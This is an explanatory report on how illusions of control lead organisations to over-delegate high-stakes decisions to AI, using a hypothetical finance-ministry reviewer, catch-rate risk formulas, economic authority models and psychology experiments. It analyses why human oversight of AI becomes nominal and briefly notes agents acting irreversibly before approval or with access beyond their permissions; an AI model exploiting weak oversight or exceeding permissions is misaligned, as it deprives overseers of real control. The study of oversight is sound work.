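# Perceived control and the decision to delegate high-stakes authority to AI

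## What it means to feel in control of a delegated decision

Perceived control is how far a person or institution believes it can influence, correct or stop a process, whereas actual control is how far its interventions would change the outcome. The difference matters whenever someone delegates a decision. It has become a practical question in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because organisations that let AI systems make consequential decisions commonly have a person who can approve, correct or halt what the system does. Psychologists have studied mistaken feelings of control since the 1970s, and economists have also studied who really decides inside an organisation.

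In a hypothetical finance ministry, an AI system looks for bank accounts that move stolen money and drafts orders to freeze them. No order takes effect until an official approves it. She receives 240 orders a day and has about two minutes for each. She sees a summary written by the system but cannot open the bank records behind it. She can approve an order with one click, but must write a justification to refuse one. On the ministry's risk form, she rates the system's risk as "low" because a person approves every action. In this example, six of the day's orders would freeze an innocent person's account, and she stops one of them.

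Her perceived control is high, which is understandable because she can refuse any order and sometimes does. But her actual control over serious errors is the catch rate, the share of them that oversight detects and stops in time, and here it is one in six. If she believes the catch rate is close to 100%, she has an illusion of control, meaning her perceived control is greater than her actual control.

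The term "illusion of control" comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, whose paper *The Illusion of Control* (1975) defined it as expecting a higher probability of success than the objective odds warrant. A reference entry from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, *Illusion of Control*, defines it more broadly as perceiving more control over one's own behaviour or surroundings than one can have. The broader definition suits oversight better because an overseer's task is mostly to prevent failures. The entry also distinguishes the illusion from optimism. Optimists expect things to go well whatever the cause, whereas people with an illusion of control expect things to go well because of their own involvement. An official who thinks an AI system seldom errs may be too optimistic about the system. If she thinks it errs often but that she will catch the errors, her mistake is about her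 own ability to catch them, and better statistics on the system's accuracy would not correct it.

### Delegation, and the person in the loop

Delegation here means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act. It involves more than splitting a job into parts. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. Formally, the official has transferred none of these, because she still makes the final decision. Whether she has delegated in practice depends on how much has already been decided when an order reaches her.

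An arrangement like hers has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's output before it takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also apply the term to people who give feedback or label data, and they trace it to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews the aggregate results. Approving each decision is the strongest and slowest of the three, and it becomes rubber-stamping as volume rises.

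AI agents, systems that carry out many steps toward a goal with little supervision, pose a more basic difficulty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. An owner who approves each action loses the time she meant to save, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she sees some harms too late.

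The phrase "human in the loop" means little unless we know where in the process the person is involved and what information she receives. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves only an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. It also notes that an agent that asks for approval after taking an irreversible action has only notified the user, who can no longer control that action.

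Nominal oversight is oversight that exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. Several recent works use other terms for similar ideas. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the use of "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, and liken it to greenwashing. Taken literally, the definition of nominal oversight also covers a diligent reviewer of a nearly faultless system, because she would have almost nothing to change. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that oversight is nominal, and one also has to check whether the reviewer catches the errors that do occur.

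Another question is whether the reviewer can catch mistakes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The official has causal power, the only one of the four that an organisation chart would show, because her refusal stops an order. She mostly lacks epistemic access because she cannot see the bank records. Her self-control is doubtful by the two-hundredth order of the day, and her intentions depend partly on whether the ministry rewards her for accuracy or for clearing the queue.

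Automation bias is accepting an automated system's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. An official who looks only at the accounts the system flags, for example, has also accepted its judgment on all the others. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that the bias can arise even when a person keeps formal authority. Automation bias lowers a person's actual control, whereas an illusion of control is a false belief about how much control there is. The two often occur together, but an official could defer to the system and know that she was doing so. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the human alternative.

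### Trust, and the wish to decide for oneself

Perceived control is easily confused with trust, which here means the belief that the system will perform well. The standard definition in organisational research, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), goes a little further. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last clause distinguishes trust from perceived control, because trust is what a person relies on when she could not intervene.

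Mayer and colleagues add that control mechanisms can produce cooperation without trust. An employee may work readily with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. They were writing about two people in an organisation, where the trustee has a will of their own, so applying the idea to software is an analogy, though a useful one. An official who thinks poorly of an AI system may still agree to deploy it because she will approve every order. Her delegation then rests on perceived control alone. Telling her that the system makes mistakes might not change her mind, because she already knows it does and relies on the approval step to deal with them.

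Tomašev and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean matching trust to the true capabilities of whoever receives the task. Perceived control also needs to be calibrated, but to the overseer's own capabilities.

People may also want to keep a decision simply because they like having it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, give this wish a precise meaning. Suppose a manager is exactly indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option amounts to a gamble, with its own payoffs and odds. Ask her later, with no mention of delegation, what sure sum she would accept in place of each gamble. If she would take 90 for the gamble that came from deciding herself and 100 for the one that came from delegating, then she was giving up 10 for the right to decide. The general form is:

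intrinsic value of the decision right = sure value of the delegated gamble − sure value of the gamble under one's own control

The manager may know exactly how much influence she has and still give something up to keep it. Her wish to decide, on its own, makes her less likely to delegate. But an approval button may satisfy that wish while the system does most of the deciding.

### Formal and real authority

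Economists can describe the official's position without referring to anyone's psychology. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." One of their examples is the external member of a thesis jury who first gets involved when the finished thesis arrives. She has the right to reject it but no time to investigate it properly, so she usually has to accept it, and someone else has the real authority.

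Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. The principal learns enough to judge for herself with probability *E*, and the agent learns enough to make a recommendation with probability *e*. Her best project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average, where α measures how well their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, the principal can expect

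*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B*

The first part of the formula covers cases in which she is informed and picks what she wants. The second covers cases in which she is uninformed and approves whatever the agent proposes, which gives the agent real authority. If the finance official understands one order in ten well enough to judge it, and the system has a recommendation nine times in ten, she decides 10 cases in a hundred and the system decides 81, although she has the right to refuse in all hundred. In the other 9, neither has enough information and nothing happens.

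The same formula gives the value of looking more closely, which is (1 − α*e*) × *B*. If the agent is informed half the time and its choices are worth half as much to the principal as her own, looking more closely is worth 0.75 of *B*. If both figures are 0.9, it is worth 0.19 of *B*. The better the agent's record, the less reason she has to look. Overload also discourages looking, because each additional subordinate makes it harder to attend to all of them. Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole also cover the stop button, which they call contingent delegation: the agent goes ahead without approval, and the principal can halt the work afterwards at some loss to herself. She will halt it only if that prevents a larger loss than it causes, so when halting the work would cause a large loss, she will let smaller ones happen.

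*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation in which a person and an AI work on the same decision. Even when the person has the final say, a good AI reduces the effort they put into learning about the case, because they can fall back on its recommendation. In a simple version of the model, the person's chance of being informed is 1 − β*q*, where *q* is the chance that the AI finds the right answer for the organisation and β is how well that answer suits the person. If β is 0.8, the person is informed in 60% of cases when the AI succeeds half the time, but in only 28% when it succeeds 90% of the time. Athey and colleagues also find conditions under which the organisation does better with a less reliable AI, because the person then puts more effort into learning about the case.

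Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI and argues that a system can also acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the sign-off. Some of that authority may lie with the vendor, whose training determined which recommendations the system will make. Customers cannot undo that training by rewriting their prompts. A system's technical access may also exceed its permissions, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that assessors consider what a system can actually cause as well as what its operators allow.

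Two features of the original model limit what it can show about AI. First, nobody in it is deceived. The principal knows that she is rubber-stamping the agent's proposals, and she is right to do so, because on average they are better than anything she could pick blindly. Rubber-stamping can therefore be efficient, and it becomes an illusion of control only when someone counts it as a check on the agent. Second, α is positive, so the agent's favourite project always does the principal some good. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that an agent might sometimes impose very bad decisions, and offer this as a reason for the principal to keep formal authority. But that authority protects her only if she is informed when a bad proposal comes, and a long run of good ones gives her less and less reason to stay informed. This seems to me the model's most troubling implication for an AI system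 that is usually right and occasionally disastrous.

### The argument in five steps

This report examines whether mistaken beliefs about control lead people and institutions to give AI more high-stakes authority than they otherwise would. The claim that they do has five steps, and each could fail even if the others held.

1. People overestimate their control. Experienced overseers might instead know quite well how little they catch, or might underestimate it.
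2. The overestimate lowers the risk they perceive. This fails if their sense of risk comes from somewhere else, such as the system's record or how dreadful a failure would be.
3. Visible means of control make them delegate more. Cost and workload might drive the decision instead, so that the official's ministry would have bought the system with or without an approval button.
4. Actual oversight is weaker than they believe. If reviewers do catch nearly everything they expect to catch, their confidence is sound and the extra delegation may be perfectly sensible.
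5. Institutions carry the error into their assessments. A risk form records that an approval step exists, someone treats this as a known reduction in danger, and the residual risk (the expected loss that remains after safeguards are counted, for which there is a simple formula) comes out too low. An institution that measured its reviewers' catch rate could avoid this even if every one of them were overconfident.

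The first and fourth steps look alike but need different evidence. Showing that people generally overestimate their control, in games of chance for example, would not show that people who oversee AI miss serious errors, and a poor catch rate would not show that they had expected to do better. In the third step, cause and effect could be reversed, since people who have already decided to delegate have a motive to think well of their safeguards.

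People can also delegate too little, and the error can arise at several of the same points. An official who underestimates her ability to correct a system will overrate its risk and may keep a task it would do better. Algorithm aversion can lead to the same result, as can the wish to decide in someone whose beliefs about control are accurate. If the ministry's old manual procedure froze ten innocent people's accounts a day, and the new arrangement freezes five after the official has stopped one, then refusing the new arrangement would be a mistake, even though her risk rating would still be wrong.

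## How an error about control changes the calculation

The finance official rated her system's risk as "low" because she approves every order. An expected yearly loss can take the place of that word:

R = N × p × (1 − c) × L

*R* is the residual risk, *N* is the number of decisions delegated in a year, *p* is the share of them that contain a serious error, *c* is the catch rate, and *L* is the loss from each error that gets through. Oversight affects *R* only through *c*. Analysts in other industries have long used similar formulas. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a dangerous chain of events begins (*N* × *p* in the formula above), the probability that it runs to the end (1 − *c*), and the harm if it does (*L*).

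The figures in the examples below are invented. Suppose an organisation delegates 10,000 decisions a year to an AI system, and 0.1% of them contain a serious error. Each of these ten errors costs $5 million if nobody stops it, for a total of $50 million. The organisation assumes that its reviewers catch 95% of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $2.5 million. The system brings in $10 million a year, so delegating looks worthwhile.

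### The chain behind the catch rate

To stop an error, a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, have the authority and time to act, and have a stop that works. If each link has a probability of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the catch rate is their product. Say the four probabilities are 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9:

c = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.40

Six errors in ten get through, even though none of these links looks alarming. The expected loss is about $29.8 million, which is twelve times the assessed figure and nearly $20 million more than the system brings in. To break even, the reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors. Perfecting one link would not be enough. A stop that never failed would raise *c* only to 0.45, and unlimited time and authority would raise it to 0.58. If the four links were equally reliable, each would have to work almost 99%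 of the time to produce the assumed 95%.

Reliability engineers have used similar chains for decades. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a group from industry and the regulators wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which covers how much credit a safety assessment may give to each safeguard. A safeguard has to include a way to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act effectively in time. A high-level alarm on a tank therefore does not count as a complete safeguard, because someone has to respond to it and a valve or pump has to stop the flow.

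The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides the human part of the chain into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. Failure at any of these points makes the whole action fail. Its method also treats lack of time separately. If *P*c is the probability of failing at one of the five points, and *P*t the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, the overall probability of failure is

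1 − (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*t)

If a reviewer runs out of time in 30% of cases and fails in 10% of the rest, the overall failure rate is 37%. Better training might reduce the 10% but would do little about the 30% if cases arrive too fast.

Research on AI has produced much the same list. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, the time they take, and how well the system recovers.

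How much does a mistake about *c* matter? Dividing the actual loss by the assessed loss makes *N*, *p* and *L* cancel out:

actual loss ÷ assessed loss = (1 − actual c) ÷ (1 − assumed c)

The same mistake therefore raises losses by a larger proportion when the assumed catch rate is high. An organisation that assumes 99% when the true rate is 95% will lose five times what it expects. If it assumes 50% and the true rate is 46%, it will lose only 8% more than it expects.

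There is reason to be suspicious of very high catch rates for human reviewers. Under the fuel-storage guidance, an assessor can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk when an alarm reaches the operator through a plant's ordinary control system. That is equivalent to a catch rate of 0.90, while a rate of 0.95 would mean a twentyfold reduction. Chambers (2016), of Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, warned of optimistic claims in such assessments, especially about human reliability.

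### Adding a second check

An organisation that catches too few errors might add another reviewer. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96% if they miss errors independently, but only 80% if they miss the same ones.

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) describes a fuel site that claimed three safeguards against overfilling a tank: a manual emergency shutdown with a 0.4 probability of failure, an alarm and operator response with 0.3, and an automatic valve trip with 0.42. If the safeguards failed independently, they would together let through about 5% of overfills. But Chambers and colleagues judged that they shared too many components. If the manual shutdown failed every time the operator missed the alarm, about 12.6% would get through, two and a half times as many.

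Human checkers have the same problem. The fuel-storage guidance gives no credit to a checker when the mistake came from an error in information that both the checker and the person being checked relied on. A second official at the finance ministry who reads the same summaries as the first would therefore add very little.

### When oversight fails at the highest stakes

So far every error has cost the same and been equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that 95% of the ten yearly errors are ordinary, costing $1 million each, and that reviewers catch 95% of those. The other 5% cost $100 million each, and reviewers catch only 20% of them.

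| | Errors a year | Loss per error | Catch rate | Expected loss a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary errors | 9.5 | $1 million | 0.95 | $0.5 million |
| High-stakes errors | 0.5 | $100 million | 0.20 | $40 million |
| Sum of the two | 10 | | | $40.5 million |
| Calculation from averages | 10 | $5.95 million | 0.9125 | $5.2 million |

The calculation from averages is too low by a factor of almost eight, although both averages are correct. The reviewers really do catch 91% of errors, so nobody need have overestimated that rate. Measured by value, however, they prevent only 32% of the possible losses. The discrepancy arises because errors are harder to catch when they cost more. In statistical terms, the average loss per error is

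average of (1 − c) × average of L + covariance of (1 − c) and L

where the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. Here the averages contribute about $0.5 million per error and the covariance about $3.5 million.

The organisation would be slow to learn of its mistake from experience. A high-stakes error occurs about once every two years, and one gets past the reviewers about once every two and a half years. In a year without a high-stakes error, the organisation loses around half a million dollars and has a record of catching nearly every error.

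There is good reason to expect this pattern in some organisations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method adjusts the probability of human error for 20 kinds of condition, including unfamiliar situations, unreliable information, mental fatigue, and time pressure and stress. An emergency can involve several of these at once. An organisation that measures its catch rate on routine cases may therefore learn very little about its catch rate in the cases it most fears.

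Murray and colleagues build a separate risk model for each scenario, which avoids the averaging mistake if the scenarios separate the costly cases from the routine ones. A calculation from averages can also overstate the loss, which happens when the covariance is negative. This may be the case if an organisation sends its largest cases to an experienced reviewer with plenty of time.

### More control on paper, more delegation

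An organisation's belief about control can also change how much it delegates. Suppose it expands delegation until the assessed loss reaches a fixed budget *B*. The number of decisions it delegates is then

N = B ÷ (p × (1 − assumed c) × L)

With a budget of $2.5 million and the same *p* and *L* as in the first example, an assumed catch rate of 0.90 allows 5,000 decisions a year. Raising the assumption to 0.95 allows 10,000. If the actual catch rate stays at 0.40, the real loss rises from $14.9 million to $29.8 million, while the assessed loss stays at $2.5 million. The real loss doubles at any actual catch rate, as long as that rate stays the same. The rate may fall, however, because the same reviewers now have half as long for each case.

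A real improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 would leave the loss at $2.5 million and let the organisation delegate twice as much work. That may be a good use of better oversight, but anyone who expected the improvement to halve the losses would be disappointed.

Engineers use a similar stopping rule in layer of protection analysis, the method behind the fuel-site assessments. As Chambers describes it, the analyst starts with how often an accident would happen without safeguards, reduces that frequency for each safeguard, and compares the result with a fixed target. If the frequency meets the target, no further action is necessary.

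Banks provide evidence that a risk limit can govern the scale of an activity. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, studied eight large US banks and securities firms using their published estimates of value-at-risk, a loss that a firm should exceed only with some small probability. Over the financial cycle, value-at-risk varied widely relative to the firms' assets but much less relative to their capital. The firms borrowed to hold more assets when measured risk was low and shed assets when it was high. This fits the fixed-budget rule quite well, with capital as the budget. However, the findings concern market risk, and measured risk moved broadly with the volatility implied by option prices, so they do not show how firms respond to a mistaken belief about human oversight.

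People who feel safer tend to take more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* models this for an AI laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy. In his basic model, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where *C* is capability and *S* is the amount of safety work. The laboratory's payoff if it avoids catastrophe is *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better it considers life without AI than the catastrophe. The laboratory maximizes its expected payoff, the product of the two, by choosing C = S − k, as long as *S* is greater than *k*.

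If *k* is 1 and *S* is 2, the laboratory chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the safety work doubles to 4, the laboratory chooses a capability of 3 and its chance falls to 47%. The extra safety work makes catastrophe more likely, even though the laboratory understands the risk perfectly and prefers the new gamble. Under an illusion of control, in which the laboratory wrongly believes that *S* has doubled when it is still 2, it also chooses a capability of 3, but without the extra protection its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 22%.

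These results depend on the laboratory always having more to gain from greater capability. Trammell points out that airline passengers would gain very little from reckless flying, so once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of a crash per flight. He expects compensation usually to offset only part of a safety improvement, and many studies of other activities have found little or no compensation. The fixed-budget rule has a similar limit, because an organisation with only 6,000 suitable decisions cannot delegate 10,000.

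An institution can also respond by delegating more dangerous decisions. In the formula, raising the assumed value from 0.90 to 0.95 allows *L* to double while *N* stays the same. *AI Safety* (2024) compares this to giving chalk to a climber who will eventually fall. The chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. The comparison assumes that the safety measure only delays a failure until the system is more powerful. It no longer holds if better oversight prevents the failure altogether.

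### When an organisation underestimates its control

In the earlier example, the organisation faces a possible $50 million in losses and a $10 million benefit. If it assumes its reviewers catch 70% of errors when they would really catch 95%, it expects to lose $15 million, refuses to delegate, and gives up a net gain of $7.5 million a year. Real estimates can err in this direction. Chambers and colleagues judged some of the values in the fuel-site assessments to be overcautious. Fear of a recent failure can have the same effect by raising the estimate of *p*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that experts may overestimate the likelihood of an event like one that recently made headlines.

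A mistake about control changes the decision only if the assumed and actual catch rates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, which is 80% here. An organisation that assumes 99% when the actual rate is 85% will lose $7.5 million instead of the $0.5 million it expected, but delegating is still the right choice because the benefit is $10 million.

The old procedure's errors count too, as they did at the finance ministry. If it lost $25 million a year, even the AI system with a 40% catch rate adds only $4.8 million in losses, which is less than its $10 million benefit.

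### Limits of the formula

The formula is more useful for seeing how the quantities interact than for producing a reliable dollar figure. A new system has no long record from which to estimate *p*, and a trial of 3,000 decisions without a serious error would show only that *p* is probably below about 0.1%. The catch rate is even harder to estimate. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors have about a one-in-nine chance of catching all of the next ten. Errors that nobody notices may also never be recorded, which would make the catch rate look higher than it is.

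Murray and colleagues acknowledge that data on harm from AI are scarce. They ask experts for ranges and run simulations to obtain a distribution of possible losses. The ranges can be very wide. In the first example, if *p* could be from 0.01% to 1% and *c* from 0.40 to 0.95, the expected loss could be from $250,000 to $300 million.

The formula also leaves out the harm that overseers can do. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors and biases, and an official who refuses a correct order may let a thief keep the money. *p* can also depend on *c*. The fuel-storage guidance warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work. A team would make the same mistake if it released a less accurate system because a person will review the output.

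*L* presents the greatest difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk if current trends continue. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Suppose a system would make one $100 billion error in a century. Raising the catch rate from 0.90 to 0.99 would reduce the expected loss from $100 million a year to $10 million, but nobody could measure that improvement from the system's own record.

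An average is also a poor guide for an organisation that one failure would destroy. A firm with $60 million in reserves could not survive a single $100 million error, however good its other years were. If *L* has no upper bound, the expected loss may not be finite. The organisation then needs another rule, such as refusing to delegate any decision whose worst outcome it could not survive.

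## Laboratory experiments on judging control

An organisation that overestimates its reviewers' catch rate will underestimate its losses, but people may not usually err in this direction. Psychologists have looked for such a tendency since the 1970s, mostly in experiments with lottery tickets, coin tosses and lights. The advantage of these tasks over a real workplace is that the experimenter knows exactly how much control each participant has, which is usually none.

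### Langer's lottery tickets

In the best-known experiment from Langer's 1975 paper, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards picturing football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card. The experimenter gave another 26 people a card matching one that somebody in the first group had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked the owners what price they would take to sell their tickets back. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) gives the average prices as $8.67 for people who had chosen their ticket and $1.96 for people who had not.

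Langer took this gap to mean that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win. For this to explain the whole gap, someone who values a ticket at its chance of winning times the prize would have to think a chosen ticket was 4.4 times as likely to win as an assigned one.

But people can ask different prices for tickets for reasons other than the chance of winning. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) points out that people who picked a card may have liked the player on it, or may have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it then won. Ownership also affects prices. *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation* (Nichols, Stich and Leslie, 1995) describes a study in which students predicted they would sell a university mug for $3.73, then asked for $5.40 once they had it. Both of Langer's groups owned their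 tickets, however, so ownership explains the gap only if choosing a ticket makes it feel more like one's own.

In another of Langer's experiments, some participants learned their three lottery numbers one at a time over several days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to exchange their tickets for ones in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual learners were also more confident of winning. Regret or attachment could explain why people refused to swap, but neither explains the higher confidence as easily.

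### Early wins

In a companion paper, also from 1975, Langer and Jane Roth asked people to call 30 coin tosses. They fixed the results so that everyone was right 15 times. One group had most of its wins early, another had most of them late, and a third had them spread evenly. Afterwards, the early winners rated their ability to predict coin tosses higher than the other two groups did.

In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment online with 289 people and the same three sequences. The early winners remembered about 1.5 more correct calls than the early losers did, and expected to make about 5.7 more correct calls in the next 100 tosses. Both differences were modest, at a little under 0.4 standard deviations. The difference between early winners and early losers was statistically significant for only one of the five questions, and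 none met the threshold the researchers had set in advance for decisive evidence. A meta-analysis by Stefan and David (2013) had put the average effect of such sequences at 0.89 standard deviations, but it drew on only four experiments with 312 participants in total, hardly more than in this replication.

The two differences that Eben and colleagues found are nearly the same rate, since 1.5 extra wins in 30 tosses is 5 in 100. The early winners' confidence about the future may therefore have been a fairly sensible projection from a misremembered past. Their mistake was to treat coin-calling as a skill and to give the first few results too much weight when counting their wins.

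### A button and a light

Coin-calling has only one kind of trial, in which the participant makes a guess. To measure control properly, one also needs to know what happens when the person does nothing. Psychologists use the difference between the two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a light comes on after 75% of button presses and 25% of the time when nobody presses, ΔP is 0.5, and the button has a real but imperfect effect. Now suppose the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses the button, and someone presses it in 20 of 40 trials.

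| | Light came on | Light stayed off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pressed | 15 | 5 |
| Did not press | 15 | 5 |

ΔP is 15/20 − 15/20, or zero. The button does nothing, but the participant has seen the light follow her press 15 times and fail to only five times. To discover that she has no control, she has to give equal attention to the trials in which she did not press. If she wants the light on and presses in 36 of the 40 trials, she will see about 27 apparent successes and have only four trials for comparison. If she presses every time, she cannot work out ΔP.

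In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson used problems like this with depressed and nondepressed students, who chose whether to press a button and then estimated how much control they had over a green light. When the light came on often regardless of what they did, the nondepressed students tended to claim control they did not have. The depressed students' estimates were more accurate. This result led to the theory of depressive realism, which holds that depressed people judge their own influence more accurately than nondepressed people do.

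That theory has not held up well. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with two new samples in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*. According to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*, participants with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in the first sample, and in the second their symptoms did not predict any bias. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser* quotes a researcher who objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that depressive realism had appeared only under certain conditions. *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments* suggests that those conditions are narrow, since the effect appeared only when "not pressing" was an explicit option alongside "pressing."

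*Depressive realism and clinical depression* gives a more basic reason for doubt, which is that the depressed patients gave consistently more negative judgments. Where they looked more accurate, as in the problem where they had no control, this was largely because they had applied the wrong rule to worse information. Someone who always gives a low estimate will do well whenever the right answer is zero. An institution would therefore be unwise to assume that a pessimistic reviewer is well calibrated.

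### Why people might misjudge their control

Langer's explanation was that people confuse chance with skill. Choice, familiarity, competition and personal involvement matter in tasks that take skill, so when a game of chance includes them, people respond as if skill mattered there too. In one of her experiments, participants cut cards against an opponent who seemed either confident or nervous. The opponent's manner would be useful to know in a contest of skill, but it cannot affect which card is higher.

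In 1998, Suzanne Thompson and colleagues proposed a more general account, the control heuristic. They argued that people judge their control by whether they intended an outcome and whether they see a connection between their action and the outcome, for instance because the outcome quickly followed. This shortcut usually works, because when people act to get a result and it follows, their action often did cause it. It fails with the light that comes on 75% of the time. A participant who wants the light on, presses the button, and sees the light come on can conclude that she has control without checking what happens when she doesn't press.

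A third possibility is that people reason quite well from misleading evidence. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020) tested this with 48 adults who moved a hand in a circle, out of sight, while watching a dot on a screen. The dot followed the hand in half of the 300 trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial in the rest. Participants claimed control in 88% of the trials in which they had it and in 36% of those in which they did not. At these rates, claims of control were correct about 71% of the time.

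Participants made the false claims mostly when the replayed movement happened to match their own. Yon and colleagues compared two models of how people decided. In the first, people relied only on the match between hand and dot, while the second added a general inclination to claim control. The first model accounted for 66.5% of the variation between participants in the strength of the illusion, and the second raised this only to 66.9%. The result shows that an illusion of control can arise without an inflated view of oneself, but not that it always does. The task made chance matches common because every movement was a circle in the same direction.

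Each of these explanations can be true in different situations, but their predictions differ. If skill cues are enough to create the illusion, letting people choose among identical tickets should make them expect to win more often, even if they have no other evidence of control. Researchers have tested this prediction many times.

### Does choosing make people expect to win?

Researchers have long had doubts about Langer's results. Clark and Wohl describe a series of experiments with coins and dice in which Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec struggled to reproduce her effects on confidence and betting. One experiment recruited regular gamblers, who should have been especially prone to the illusion, but its findings were inconclusive. Yet when the researchers talked to their participants afterwards, they heard many misunderstandings that sounded much like an illusion of control. Ladouceur later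 asked experienced gamblers to think aloud while they played, and classified most of what they said about the game as irrational or erroneous.

*the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, drew attention to four experiments from 1995 in which Kühberger and colleagues failed to replicate the lottery result. Kühberger's team suggested that behind the published successes there might be "a sea of unreported failures to replicate." Nichols and colleagues replied that there might equally be unpublished successes, and that their own replication in the United States had worked. They thought culture might explain the difference, as Kühberger's participants were presumably Austrian. They also cited an experiment by Wortman (1975), in which people who drew one of two marbles from a can without looking felt more able to influence the colour than people for whom the experimenter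 drew. *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) reported that having a choice in a game of chance made people feel luckier and think they were more likely to win.

Economists, who usually pay participants according to their decisions, have found little sign of the illusion of control. In *Click'n'Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016), 331 people faced a screen with 100 boxes, one of which hid a bomb. They earned 10 euro cents for each box they collected but lost everything if one of them held the bomb. Anyone who felt in control of the outcome should have collected more boxes. In the standard version, participants decided when to stop an automatic collection process, and the experimenter rolled dice to place the bomb. These participants collected 49 boxes on average. People who rolled the dice themselves collected 50, or 49 if they had practised with the dice beforehand. People who clicked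 to collect each box took 47. These differences were no larger than one would expect by chance. All four groups put their chance of winning at 51% or 52% on average, which was very nearly correct.

People may still like having control when they do not think it helps. Filippin and Crosetto describe an earlier experiment by Charness and Gneezy in which 68% of participants preferred to roll the die themselves when it cost nothing, but only 9% did when it cost 5% of their money. An experimenter who saw only the first figure might mistake a mild preference for a false belief that rolling the die oneself improves the odds.

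Klusowski and colleagues posed the most thorough challenge to the effect of choice. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their plans in advance, expecting the effect to be robust. In the first seven experiments, participants either chose their numbers or colours in a lottery or received them at random. Those who chose did not feel more likely to win, and they did not bet more money. In one experiment, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. In two experiments with identical-looking chocolates, people who picked their own neither expected to like it more nor actually did.

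To test whether the measures were too crude to detect a real difference in belief, the researchers ran a lottery in which some participants saw numbers that all had a 35% chance of winning, while others saw numbers with chances from 10% to 60%. When the chances were equal, people bet 18 cents whether or not they could choose their number. When the chances differed, those who could choose bet 25 cents and those who couldn't bet 20 cents. Participants did become more confident when choosing gave them an advantage.

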